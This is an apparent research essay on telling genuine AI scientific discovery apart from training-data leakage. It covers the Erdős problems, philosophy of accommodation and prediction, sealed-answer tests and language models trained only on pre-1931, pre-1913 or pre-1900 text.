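The co-scientist probably didn't have the answer, but it had nearly everything needed to reach it. A partial leak like this makes a lucky guess more likely to match. If the 2023 paper left only about five plausible explanations, a guess would match 20% of the time instead of 1%. In the unpublished pamphlet case, that would lower the probability that a system with a matching answer has a reliable method from 89% to 58%. The failure of the other seven systems doesn't rule out such easy guessing, because seven independent guessers would all miss about 21% of the time at those odds.

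The match is still some evidence that the system can combine published results without sharing the specialists' assumptions. But it is one case, and Penadés calls it "the perfect system to test" because the pieces were already available. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper".

### The ten Erdős problems

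The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each one as open or solved. According to a description that Feng and colleagues quote, "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom suspected modern mathematics could solve many of the more obscure problems.

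In 2025 a mathematician named Sawhney typed one of the problems into ChatGPT. "It just told me there was a reference," he told Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

In an October post, Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

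Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. This seems unfair, at least on Sawhney's account, because the model's output attributed the solution to somebody else. Weil left that out of his post. Finding papers that the site's maintainer had missed is a useful ability, but it shows skill at searching the literature and gives little evidence about whether the model could have solved the problems.

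It is harder to tell whether the system had access to the answer when it gives a proof and no reference. Feng and colleagues could grade 200 answers from Aletheia's December 2025 run as right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones addressed the problem as Erdős probably meant it. Aletheia had identified a solution in the literature for five of those 13, and the team later found earlier solutions for three more. The remaining five seemed new, though the count had been as high as nine before the team and outside experts finished looking. Searching the literature and working out what each problem meant took longer than checking the proofs.

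A proof in Lean wouldn't have helped with this, because it can't show whether somebody had proved the theorem before.

Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians working without AI very rarely duplicate earlier results in this way. They think it happened so often here because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when first found. If so, there is a considerable chance that an obscure question has a forgotten solution, but this is very unlikely for a question that specialists have worked on for decades.

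AI systems have since solved open problems outright. Physics World describes how a language model solved Erdős problem 1196 when prompted directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two, with a budget of $300 per problem. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68, according to Epoch AI. A forgotten reference doesn't plausibly explain results like these. Epoch AI also points out that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models, so the same problems will be much weaker tests of those models.

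### When the training data are secret

Often nobody outside the company can determine whether the system already had access to the answer. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the specialists' own reasons for accepting the answer, but it leaves the system's reliability in doubt.

An investigator can take the lowest and highest probabilities of access that informed people would defend, and check whether the conclusion changes between them. For the published pamphlet, if those were 5% and 40%, the probability of a reliable method after a match would be about 79% at the low end and about 25% at the high end. In that case, the match wouldn't show whether the system is reliable.

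The developer is usually the one who could narrow the range, because it holds the training data and can let specialists search them for the decisive step as well as the exact words. If a company announces a discovery but will neither allow such a search nor report the results of its own, readers have a reason to assume a probability near the top of the range. Feng and colleagues sensibly treat their own results as an upper limit on how much is new until other people have looked.

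Better records of the run would also help, even when the training data stay secret. The co-scientist listed the papers it considered relevant to each hypothesis, including about fifteen for the hypothesis about tails. Penadés says this list wasn't in the preprint and that it would have been good to include it. With the list and the full prompt, other phage biologists could have judged how much of the answer was already in print.

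If the range is still wide, the investigator needs a different test, using answers that experts have kept unpublished or a model trained only on text older than the answer.

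## When a match with material the system was trained on still counts

When a system matches an answer in its training material, the match is poor evidence of how it would do on a new question, but it can still be worth something. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that a theory gets no support from evidence its author built it to fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". On that view, evaluators could ignore every match with the training material, but simple counterexamples show that he was wrong. They also help to show when such a match counts as evidence.

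### The urn and the class average

Howson's counterexample is an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose somebody draws a ticket a thousand times, noting its colour and putting it back each time, and 600 of the draws are black. She concludes that between 57% and 63% of the tickets are black. She built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, but they support it very well, because a range calculated this way includes the true proportion about 95% of the time. It helps that she already knew how the draws were made. Each had the same chance of being black, so she had only one number to find.

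In a simpler example from Mayo, a teacher averages a class's scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and gets 1,080. The claim that the class average is 1,080 comes straight from the scores, and the scores clearly support it.

Mayo thinks Giere's argument confuses two meanings of "no matter what". The teacher's method was certain to produce an average that fitted the scores, no matter what the scores were. But that doesn't mean the claim that the class average was 1,080 would have fitted them no matter what the true average was. If the true average had been 1,050, the scores would have averaged 1,050 and the claim would not have fitted them. A fit is worthless as evidence for a claim only if it would have been just as likely had the claim been false.

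The value of a match depends on which claim we are testing. Suppose a developer trains a system on 500 medieval manuscripts whose dates scholars agree on, and the system then gives the agreed date for all 500. This is excellent evidence that the system can reproduce the scholars' dates, but poor evidence that it can date a manuscript it has never seen, because a large enough network could match all 500 whether or not it could date new ones. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that some networks are so flexible that, whatever answer one added to the training data, there would be settings that reproduce it. The match is also no evidence that the dates are true, because the system would have learned any mistakes the scholars made.

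Dellsén gives another reason to reject Giere's view. Suppose a theory predicts many results correctly, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more while keeping its fit with the others. She designed the new version to fit them all, so on Giere's view none of them supports it, even though they strongly supported the less adequate version it replaced. Similarly, if the dating system got 50 unseen manuscripts right and one wrong, and the developer retrained it on all 51, then on Giere's view the 50 successes would no longer support the corrected system. That can't be right, although the developer should check that the retraining didn't damage anything.

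### Support with a condition

Worrall explains what fitted evidence can and can't do by dividing a theory into a core idea and the adjustable quantities that the core leaves open. His usual example is the wave theory of light, whose core idea is that light is a periodic disturbance in some medium. That idea leaves open the wavelength of any particular colour.

A physicist can find the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp by shining it through two narrow slits, which produces bright and dark fringes on a screen. The wavelength is the distance between the slits times the distance between neighbouring bright fringes, divided by the distance to the screen. If the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the fringes 1.18 mm apart and the screen 1,000 mm away, the wavelength is 0.00059 mm.

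The fringes support the claim that sodium light is a wave of this length only if something else supports the wave theory. They do little to support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. But if the physicist uses the same wavelength to predict the pattern from a single slit, and the experiment agrees, that result supports the wave theory too.

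Training a system is much like calculating the wavelength, because it uses data to set quantities the design leaves open. If palaeographers have other evidence that handwriting changed steadily enough to date a manuscript, the fit to the 500 manuscripts is some reason to trust the settings. It is hardly any reason to believe that handwriting changed this way. The Tamil reading of the Indus seals has the same weakness. If archaeologists already had grounds for thinking the language was related to Tamil, a good fit between the signs and Tamil words could help choose among Tamil readings. Without such grounds, the fit is much weaker evidence, as the reading in Japanese showed.

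Worrall also thinks what matters is whether a scientist needed a piece of evidence to build the theory, not whether she actually used it. Historians can rarely test this, but developers can, by leaving out one manuscript, retraining the system on the other 499, and checking whether it dates the missing one correctly. They can then repeat this for the other manuscripts, which machine-learning researchers call cross-validation. If the system is usually right, it did not need those dates to get them right, and its success counts for much more than the original match did. The test can still go wrong if the 499 include another manuscript by the same scribe, so it is safer to leave out all of a scribe's work at once. With the largest models, retraining is too expensive to repeat many times.

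### Overfitting

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober have a different worry about accommodation. Most data contain errors, so even a good theory won't fit them perfectly. A theorist who insists on a near-perfect fit will also fit the errors, which is called overfitting, and her theory will do worse on new data.

They use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

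score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, the logarithm is natural, and a higher score is better. Suppose we fit a straight line, with two adjustable quantities, to ten measurements, and the logarithm is −20. A wavy curve with seven adjustable quantities fits better and gets −17, so the measurements are about 20 times more probable under the curve. But the line scores −22 and the curve −24, so we should expect the line to predict better. Each extra quantity is worth including only if it makes the measurements at least 2.7 times more probable.

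Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If we can calculate the scores of both theories, it makes no further difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

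Evaluators of neural networks are usually in this position of ignorance, because the simple formula gives absurd results for such networks. For example, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a tissue classifier on at most 32,000 images from a Dutch hospital's slides, each labelled as metastatic or not. A network of its design has about 11 million adjustable weights, so even with a perfect fit it would score about −11 million. Labelling each image by coin toss involves no adjustable quantities and scores about −22,000. The formula therefore ranks the coin above a network that separated the two kinds of tissue almost perfectly on slides not used in training.

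Akaike's formula was never meant for models with far more parameters than data. Scorzato likewise concludes that we can't dismiss these networks by counting their parameters, but stresses that their predictive success doesn't establish how reliable they are. That leaves a record of success, like Penny's, on data the developer held back.

Even held-back data can lose their value as a test over time. Scorzato notes that most research on deep networks has relied on a few popular datasets. Designers who have read about earlier results on one of these datasets may choose designs that suit it, even if they never train on the test portion.

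### An advantage of older evidence

Dellsén argues that accommodation has its own advantage. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, and may do so without realising. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists then reported seeing the effect, though N-rays do not exist. A scientist who collects data before anybody has thought of the hypothesis can't bend them to fit it.

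Dellsén shows that more trustworthy data give a hypothesis more support, other things being equal. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they are not. We weight these by our confidence in the data. If we are 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30%, or 79%. If we are only 90% sure of predicted data, it has a probability of 75%. Accommodated data lose this advantage for someone who collected the data herself and knows that they are sound. Dellsén accepts that prediction usually has advantages too, and thinks there is often no obvious way to tell which advantages are greater.

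The argument is sound, but the advantage seems to come from the age of the data, not from accommodation. Astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century could not have adjusted their measurements to fit Einstein's theory, yet the orbit is usually described as a prediction of that theory.

Experts who judge an AI system's answers can be swayed, as Blondlot's colleagues were. A specialist who reads a system's argument for a new attribution may be influenced by it, whereas no AI system influenced an attribution that specialists published in 1950. That independence is the advantage Dellsén describes, and it makes the old answer more trustworthy even if the answer was in the training material. A match can help show that the system could have found the answer only if developers kept it out of that material.

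### Patterns shared by two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti think the test used so far, whether a particular answer was in the training material, is the wrong one. Starting from White's definitions, they treat training as selecting one setting of the weights from all the possible ones. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input. On a simple reading, every correct answer about an unseen image would then be a prediction.

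They reject this reading because training selects for patterns that many images share. They take their idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots form five evenly spaced bars, a much shorter description will do.

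An unseen slide from the Radboud University Medical Center, where the training slides came from, has the same kinds of pattern as those slides, including the effects of Radboud's staining. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore count a correct answer about it as a pure accommodation, at least in the ideal case. A slide from the Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital shares the patterns that mark metastases but has staining of its own, so a correct answer about it is partly accommodation and partly prediction. (The network did almost as well at Canisius as at Radboud.)

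To measure the mixture, they define a prediction score. The last part of the network before its verdict turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, which they treat as a point in space and scale so that every point is at distance 1 from the origin. The score of a new image is

S = (average distance to the k nearest training images) / √2

None of the numbers is negative, so no two points can be more than √2 apart, and S always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the network represents the new image exactly as it represents some training images, and a score of 1 means the new image has nothing in common with any training image.

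With k set to 10, the correct answers about Canisius images had a median score of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the wrong answers. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21, and the network's confidence in the correct answers fell as the score rose. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successes lean towards accommodation, and that the model is most likely to fail on the inputs least like its training data.

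Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the exercise with ESM-2, Meta's protein model with 650 million parameters. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM-2 learned to fill in missing ones. They took 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15% of each chain. For the 5,583 amino acids that ESM-2 filled in correctly, the median score was 0.17. They had to compare the proteins with a sample of 10,000 training sequences, but using the full training set could only have lowered the scores.

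The protein test shows that an input can be familiar even if its date is recent, since most new entries are related to old ones. The test is less informative about individual answers, because each protein gets one score, which applies to its easy and hard gaps alike.

A deeper problem with using the score to separate accommodation from prediction is that it measures distance after the network has processed the image. A network that has learned to ignore staining will place a Canisius slide close to the Radboud slides, and the score will be low. The better a network is at ignoring irrelevant differences, the more its successes will look like accommodation. The scores for the two hospitals are nearly identical. As k rises from 1 to 1,000, the median for correct answers rises from 0.10 to 0.18 at Radboud and from 0.10 to 0.19 at Canisius. Pizzochero and Ratti read this as further evidence of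 accommodation at Canisius, but we would also expect it if the network had learned what metastases look like.

### Success under changed conditions

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the score. They argue that a model is confirmed by how well it has captured the patterns in its subject, and that the way to test this is to change the conditions and see whether the model still succeeds.

Suppose a network that relies on Radboud's staining has a 95% chance of doing well on new Radboud slides and a 10% chance of doing well at Canisius. A network that relies on the tissue itself has a 95% chance at Radboud and a 90% chance at Canisius. Success at Radboud is equally likely for both networks, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help us distinguish them. Success at Canisius is nine times as likely if the network relies on the tissue, so it has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of that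 explanation.

The change has to be one that would make the bad method fail. Moving to a second hospital is a good test of whether the network relies on staining, but not of whether the pathologists are right, because their annotations are the standard of correctness at both hospitals. If pathologists everywhere mistake some harmless feature for a metastasis, a network that has learned the same mistake will score well at both. Pizzochero and Ratti say that the network may have learned only what a pathologist would call a metastasis. To find a shared error, somebody would also have to change the standard, for example by following what happened to the patients.

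If a manuscript-dating system learns from French manuscripts and then agrees with experts on the dates of English ones, it probably doesn't rely on some peculiarity of French parchment. But if the same school of palaeographers dated both collections using the same assumptions, that agreement isn't evidence that the assumptions are correct.

### Whether a trained system can predict at all

Pizzochero and Ratti also claim that machine-learning models never make pure predictions. This follows from their definitions, and no experiment could have shown otherwise. A pure prediction would have to concern an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and they say a correct answer about such an input would be luck, so no reliable success could count as a pure prediction.

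An obvious objection is that the same would be true of people. Einstein used his theory to predict that the sun bends starlight, but he already had plenty of data about gravity. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that he also relied on principles that did not come from the data he was fitting, such as the equivalence principle (roughly, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects). They say the constraints on a machine-learning model have nothing to do with its subject.

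This reply works for the tissue classifier, which had only labelled images to learn from. It is much less convincing for a language model, because its training material includes textbooks that state the equivalence principle. If a physics student learned the principle from one of those textbooks and applied it correctly to a new problem, the student would get credit for a prediction. It is hard to see why the same success by the model should count as accommodation.

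They say that their account does not depend on the model's nature, complexity or scale. But the two models they tested produce an answer in a single pass, while current systems can reason through a problem at length. Each step of a long proof may apply a rule that appears thousands of times in the training material, so the proof would be largely accommodation by the criterion of shared patterns, as would nearly every proof by a human mathematician. Yet AI systems have now proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so familiarity with the individual steps was evidently not enough to find a proof.

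Similar questions can also have very different answers. The equations x² + y² = z² and x³ + y³ = z³ look almost the same, but the first has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers and the second has none. So a low prediction score for a question would not show that its answer was easy to get from the training material.

Their finding that a system makes more mistakes on unfamiliar problems matters less in mathematics, because Lean rejects the bad proofs. Nobody can filter out wrong answers about Dee's book this way. If the finding holds for such questions, a system's good record on familiar texts may lead us to trust it far too much on an unfamiliar one.

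Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, objects to discarding scientific outputs that are too unlike the training data, because such an output may be a mistake or a discovery and the filter would remove both. He discusses a study of small generative models in which a filter of roughly this kind removed 95% of the outputs that the researchers classed as hallucinations. He thinks scientists should instead check outputs against what they already know about the subject, though he accepts that this works only where that knowledge is mature.

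### Success without miracles

Scientific realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) apply this "no-miracles argument" to AI in *Explaining AI's successes*. They argue that a system's predictive success is evidence that it contains hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. They claim only that the argument is as strong for AI as for scientific theories.

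In the probabilistic version that Pizzochero and Ratti discuss, a system is likely to succeed if it has captured its subject and unlikely to succeed if it hasn't. The probability that a successful system has captured its subject also depends on how often comparable systems succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 90% for a system that has captured its subject and 10% for one that hasn't. If half of all comparable systems succeed, then half must have captured their subject, and a successful one has a 90% chance of being among them. If only a fifth succeed, that chance falls to about 56%. Scorzato warns that researchers are more likely to publish successful applications of machine learning than failures, so the published success rate is probably too high.

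Pizzochero and Ratti object that the argument needs novel predictions, which they think models don't make. They say that if the realist settles for success under changed conditions, training already explains that success, so there is no miracle to explain. This seems wrong. Training explains why the network fits the Radboud slides, but it explains the success at Canisius only if the network learned something that metastases at both hospitals have in common, which is roughly what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel want to conclude.

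The argument is weaker for judging what a system has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for systems it had never seen scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of correct examples to give the force on each planet, and its answers were poor.

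The researchers also looked for a formula to describe the network's answers about the strength of the force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Five samples of the network's answers produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which leaves out distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

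Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because all five samples came from the same network, and a search for a formula in inaccurate answers could easily turn up a different one each time. But the network clearly hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task. (They also gave a small version of the test to three language models from 2025, with mostly poor results, but much stronger models have since replaced them.)

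*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions a network could use.

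A network that could use 100 past positions encoded the size and shape of each orbit almost perfectly, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses, but it encoded the forces less accurately. A network that could use only two past positions encoded the forces almost perfectly and the ellipses less accurately. The first network made better long-range forecasts, so an evaluator who looked only at forecasts would have preferred it and could not have known that the second was closer to Newton's theory.

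Both networks had captured something true about orbits, so a modest form of the no-miracles argument still holds. But a network that is reliable on one kind of question may be unreliable on another, even when the same law governs both. Similarly, a system that matches historians on who wrote a pamphlet could be unreliable when asked why the author wrote it.

Liu and colleagues could look for forces inside their networks because they already knew Newton's law, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for. When nobody knows the underlying law, evaluators can still check whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent. If the dating system dates one manuscript to 1300 and another to 1350, but identifies the second as older in a separate test, at least one of its answers is wrong. Evaluators can tell this without knowing when either manuscript was written.

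## Testing on answers the system could not have seen

Investigators who can't search a system's training data can instead test it on questions whose answers it could not have seen. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this: asking for results that experts have not yet published, training a model only on old text, comparing a system's questions with what scientists went on to study, and inventing a world whose laws they write themselves.

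### Sealed answers

A sealed answer is one that some experts know but have not published, and keep from the system until it has replied. The experts record their answer, give the system the question and some background, and compare the two answers. As with the unpublished pamphlet catalogue, a match is much stronger evidence of reliability than a match with a published answer. The experts have to delay publication, and once they publish, their answer is of little use for testing later models.

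Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, *First Proof*. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the questions in early February 2026 with the answers encrypted, and released the key about a week later. Scientific American reported that publicly available models solved two of the ten in the organisers' own trials. Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that worked on the Erdős problems, solved six according to most of the experts who read its proofs, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI first thought an unreleased model had probably solved six, then withdrew its claim about one of them.

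Two of the answers turned out not to be fully secret. A proof nearly identical to the ninth already existed, and an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of the first. The scores are also hard to compare, because the organisers set no common limit on attempts and OpenAI picked the best of several for some questions.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser test. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research goal, then analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Its makers highlight seven discoveries, three of which reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not open while it ran. In one of these three, it analysed measurements from the brains of cooled mice and identified the same change in metabolism as the laboratory's unpublished manuscript.

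The unpublished finding is a good test of whether Kosmos already had the answer. The preprints are weaker tests, because the logs of a run can't show whether a preprint was in the training data. The laboratories also supplied data that they knew contained a finding, which narrowed the search. The seven discoveries are a selection, so they don't show how accurate Kosmos is in general. When independent scientists checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports, they judged 79% accurate overall, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results, which are the ones we would most like to trust.

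### Models trained on old text

A historical language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so any later discovery could serve as a test. Its developer collects old books and newspapers, removes anything modern, trains a model from scratch, and asks it about something people found out afterwards. This takes far more work than sealing an answer. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1910 would be easier, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that this doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later events.

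In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

Levine and colleagues also gave a series of pre-1931 models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, a model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but that seems a lot to infer from a one-character change when the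 model had 100 attempts.

Talkie can't be used to test whether an AI could discover relativity, because physicists had published the theory well before 1931. Levine and colleagues suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, like the helicopter and xerography.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, went back further and trained a model on text written before 1900. The model, Machina Mirabilis, also released as GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. Hla wanted it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report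 on a feature in *Nature*. This is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

The answer about pulses is less impressive than it looks, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier and the idea was available in old books. Einstein's contribution in 1905 was to say that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why dim violet light can release electrons when bright red light can't. A reader who knows this can easily read it into the model's answer when the model hasn't said it.

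Hla's training also brought in later knowledge. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that practised on the observations that overturned nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. Nobody in 1899 could have drawn up that list with confidence. The version's score on Hla's own physics test peaked at 0.58 during training, and a later version did better. Choosing the best moment and the best version by their test scores inflates the final score. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model's training text also included some material from after 1900, so Hla built a stricter one.

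Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, focused on preventing and measuring such leaks. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. They tested its knowledge of historical events, not its ability to find relativity. They described 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025 to several historical models and asked what each event was and when it happened. A Gemini model judged the answers. Under the looser of two scoring rules, an answer had to add correct information beyond the description but could get the year wrong.

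| Chat version of model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column understates the leakage, because TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff and would probably miss most leaked events too. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events (0.6 ÷ 20.3) are somewhere in its training text. For Talkie the figure is about 1.7%. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, which would lower these estimates, but leaked events probably appear less often than events from before the cutoff and are harder to recall, so the true shares could also be higher.

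Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the way libraries date periodicals. A journal that began in 1890 may carry that date on every volume, including those printed decades later. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, although Levine and colleagues describe historical models as "contamination-free by construction".

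Modern knowledge can also enter a model trained on old documents when it is taught to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues warn that feedback from modern AI systems, which helped train Talkie, brings in modern habits of thought. They built TypewriterLM's practice answers almost entirely from words in old documents, though Claude wrote the first set of questions. People then checked those questions for modern knowledge.

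### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test for historical models. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested testing for general AI by training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) also propose asking whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs on its own.

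How much the model has to discover depends on the cutoff year. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, so a model trained on German physics journals up to that year would start with some of the main ideas of general relativity. A model whose training data stopped at 1904 would have to find those ideas too.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't make the leap. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's classification of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds rules that fit many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising.

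Zahavy says induction could not have produced general relativity because a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none to correct in Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that gravitational and inertial mass are equal to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from axioms, and Einstein had to find the axioms. Zahavy concludes that the theory required abduction, which Einstein achieved by imagining physical situations, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of this. He recommends systems that can simulate the physical world.

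The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that he means a demanding kind of abduction. He accepts that a language model can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, but denies that it can invent a cause that no text has described.

The dispute is narrower than the title suggests and concerns whether an AI system could choose Einstein's physical assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a system could notice the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the field theories of electromagnetism. He counts proposing a field theory of gravity by analogy as deduction, and he thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.

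His argument is weak where it infers what a model can do after training from how it was trained. He concedes that a model that learned by reducing prediction errors can still look for contradictions between theories whose predictions are accurate. If it found one, it could propose many sets of assumptions and work out which ones remove the contradiction. Einstein didn't search that way, but his case alone can't show that no other way would succeed. He also imagined riding in a lift, but that doesn't show that a system without senses couldn't reason from a description of one.

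In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions. But he says it combined ideas from the existing literature, and he doesn't think models can yet infer general laws from sparse data. The result is evidence against the claim that language models only repeat patterns, but it doesn't show whether they can invent a new theory of gravity.

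### What a small model's failure shows

The historical models are too weak for their failures to tell us much about the best modern systems. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions where guessing would score about 25%. A modern model with little more than half as many parameters scored 51.6%. We shouldn't expect a model that struggles with school science to discover general relativity, even if language models could do so in principle.

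Suppose large language models can make such leaps, but a model as small as Machina Mirabilis would still fail 99 times in 100. If no language model can make them, it would fail every time. Its failure is only about 1.01 times as probable if language models can't make such leaps as it is if they can, so seeing it fail should hardly change our minds about whether they can.

The models also lack much of what Einstein read. Talkie's training text is mainly English and TypewriterLM's comes from English-language collections, while much of the relevant physics was in German. Poor scans garble some of the text they do have. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using Talkie's design and the same amount of computation. It did better than Talkie on average, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

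Failure does show that old text and some training in physics aren't enough at this size. That weakens the claim that even a simple system could have found the discoveries of 1905 in the existing literature. Larger models would make a better test. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than current systems, and the supply of old text is limited. For now, researchers have to choose between a model that probably doesn't already know the answer and one that might be able to find it.

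### Freezing a literature

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes another design, which tests whether a system can tell which questions are worth asking. The investigator chooses a cutoff date, gives the system only earlier papers, and freezes the questions it produces. The investigator then collects papers from a fixed period after the cutoff, finds those most relevant to each question, and has a judge decide whether scientists answered it, made progress on it, posed it themselves or ignored it. The judge also decides whether later evidence refuted the question's premise.

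Mao tried this on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. A system that looks for tensions between papers produced ten questions from 2,512 papers published before the cutoff. Scientists later answered two, made progress on seven, and posed the tenth without answering it. The best question was whether the surprisingly low amount of water reported for the planet HD 209458 b was real or came from the method of analysis. Three later analyses found a normal amount.

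The controls make ten out of ten less impressive. Astronomers took up 70% of the questions made from randomly chosen papers, because they return to most topics eventually. In a test with 125 questions from each source, scientists took up 96% of the questions from a language model asked directly for valuable ones, and 73% of the random ones. But they had answered only 15% of the model's questions and 11% of the random ones. Systems that started from tensions between papers did better on this stricter measure, with 39% of their questions answered.

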